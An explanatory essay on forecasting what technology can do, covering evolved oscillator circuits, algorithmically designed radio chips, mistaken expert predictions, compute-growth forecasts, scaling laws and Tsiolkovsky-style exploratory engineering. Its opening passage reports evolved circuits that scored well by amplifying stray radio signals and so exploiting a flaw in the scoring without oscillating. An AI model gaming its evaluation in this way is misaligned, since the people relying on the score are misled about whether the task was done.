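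Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when Layzell examined them. They were apparently amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. These circuits used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and were so sensitive that the output voltage rose when somebody held a hand near them.

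Even some of the real oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. The researchers simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated search could not have produced the evolved radio, because whoever writes a simulation must decide in advance which influences to include. That seems right in practice, since nobody simulating an oscillator would include nearby computers.

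These experiments are better evidence of unexpected methods than of unexpected abilities. An engineer with a clock or a capacitor could easily have done either task more reliably. The radio circuits did not do the task, and got their high scores through a weakness in the scoring.

### Radio chips that their designers cannot explain

Recent radio chips are better evidence about abilities, because they compete with designs that engineers have improved for decades. Small changes in the shape of a chip's metal can greatly alter how it handles radio waves. The circuit's signals and the electromagnetic fields around it also strongly affect each other, which is why *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) calls the design process extremely complex. Engineers usually start from standard templates and adjust them. *AI-Enabled End-to-End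 RF and RFIC Design* (2026), a talk summary from the International Microwave Symposium, says there is no reason to think this approach is optimal.

Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi, at the University of Southern California, searched for chip designs without machine learning. According to Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, their program divides the chip's metal into tiny pixels on up to seven layers. A single component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts. The program starts from a familiar shape such as a spiral, adds or removes metal at random, simulates the result, and keeps the change if the circuit works better.

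The chip-design program allows only layouts that existing factories can make, and Tower Semiconductor has manufactured its designs. Power amplifiers for car radar and fast wireless links reached more than 30% efficiency on chips smaller than a grain of rice. The design work took a few days to two weeks, compared with six months to a year for an expert team. Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, says he cannot explain why the computer's designs are better than his own.

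Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* describes an AI from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton that learned from many simulations how a layout's shape affects its behaviour. An engineer specifies the performance, and the AI searches for a layout without fully simulating every candidate. In tests on manufactured circuits, the layouts matched experienced engineers' designs and sometimes outperformed them. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Sengupta, goes further and reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

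Unlike Thompson's circuit, these chips do not seem to rely on physics that the designers left out. Ordinary electromagnetic theory predicts how well a given layout will work, but finding a good layout was hard. *Algorithmic Design of Nonintuitive On-Chip Multilayered Passive Networks* reports that a random search can produce several different layouts with nearly the same performance. The performance is therefore easier to predict than the layout, just as the winner of a chess game can be easier to predict than the moves.

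Strange layouts are also partly a choice, since the Princeton system has a second mode that produces more conventional designs, which engineers can check and debug more easily.

### Experts who said it could not be done

Nobody expected Layzell's radio, but experts have also been wrong about possibilities they considered carefully. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in magazine articles between 1901 and 1903 that a useful flying machine would need a new metal or force. One of his reasons was that doubling every dimension of an aircraft multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so large machines should be at a disadvantage. On 17 December 1903, about two months after the last of these articles, the Wright brothers flew 260 metres in 59 seconds.

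Newcomb's arithmetic was correct, but lift also increases with the square of speed. An aircraft twice as large in every dimension can make up the difference by flying 41% faster.

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He was thinking of experiments that fired protons at atoms. Each hit released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiments used far more energy than they produced. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way around this problem. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, the reactions could multiply by themselves. After 80 doublings, there would be enough neutrons to split every atom in about half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not yet know which element would work, but a team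 in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942.

Both men had sensible objections to the methods they knew, but treated them as objections to the goal. Other claims of impossibility have held up much better. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual-motion machines in 1775, and no inventor has since proved it wrong, because conservation of energy applies to every design, including those nobody has thought of. Famous mistakes are easier to remember than correct warnings, so we cannot tell from a few examples how often experts are wrong.

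Optimists have made the opposite mistake. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. No experiment released more energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel until 2022, and no commercial power station runs on fusion yet. In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years for one to beat the champion in a match. These optimists were right about what was possible, but that gave them no reliable way to predict when it would happen.

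### Forecasts with better support

Conservation laws and other physical limits let us predict that some things will not happen. If a company announced a chip that erased information using less energy than the Landauer limit allows, we could reject the claim without seeing the design. Such predictions apply only to what the limit covers, so this one would not rule out a reversible chip, which computes without erasing information.

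Past trends help people forecast quantities they have measured for a long time. Genewein and colleagues think it is easier to forecast how much computing power AI will have than what AI will be able to do with it. To forecast computing power, they multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to ten. Small errors in these factors compound over long periods. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the total after ten years would be about 58 times smaller.

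It also helps to check whether a trend can continue. If spending of $100 billion grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach about $950 trillion after ten years, several times what the world now produces in a year. Allowing for doubts about spending, Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a fixed AI job by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This is one of the safer kinds of forecast, because it concerns the price of something AI can already do.

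New abilities are harder to forecast from trends. A language model's error in predicting text falls fairly regularly as its training uses more computing, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. In a well-known version from 2020, ten times the computing reduces this error by about 11%. Genewein and colleagues note that such laws have predicted well over a limited range, but some simple ones have failed.

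Even a reliable scaling law may not show when a model will become useful for a particular job. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the job about once in 87 attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Steady progress on single steps would therefore look like a sudden new ability to someone who watched only completed jobs.

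Drexler's "exploratory engineering" supports forecasts that something can be built. An engineer uses established physics to design a machine that nobody can make yet, chooses parts whose behaviour is easy to calculate, and leaves wide margins for error. If the design would work, machines at least that capable are possible, even if it is not the best design or the one that people eventually build.

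The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this for spaceflight in 1903. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u, then without gravity or air resistance its gain in speed is

u × ln(starting mass / final mass).

Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. Reaching orbit takes a speed change of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, so the starting mass must be about 8.5 times the final mass. About 88% of the rocket's starting mass must therefore be hydrogen and oxygen, which is difficult but not impossible. Tsiolkovsky proposed this combination, but the rocket that launched the first satellite 54 years later burned kerosene. His calculation showed that spaceflight was possible, but not when it would happen or which design would come first.

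Exploratory engineering can fail if the engineer overlooks an important effect, and wide margins help only if the effect is small. That is why the doubts about friction and unstable surfaces in Drexler's own designs matter. Engineers reduce the risk by dividing a machine into parts and restricting how those parts affect each other. Thompson's search had no such restrictions, so exploratory engineering would have been a poor way to foresee his circuit. The method can show some of what machines will be able to do, but not how much more a search might find.
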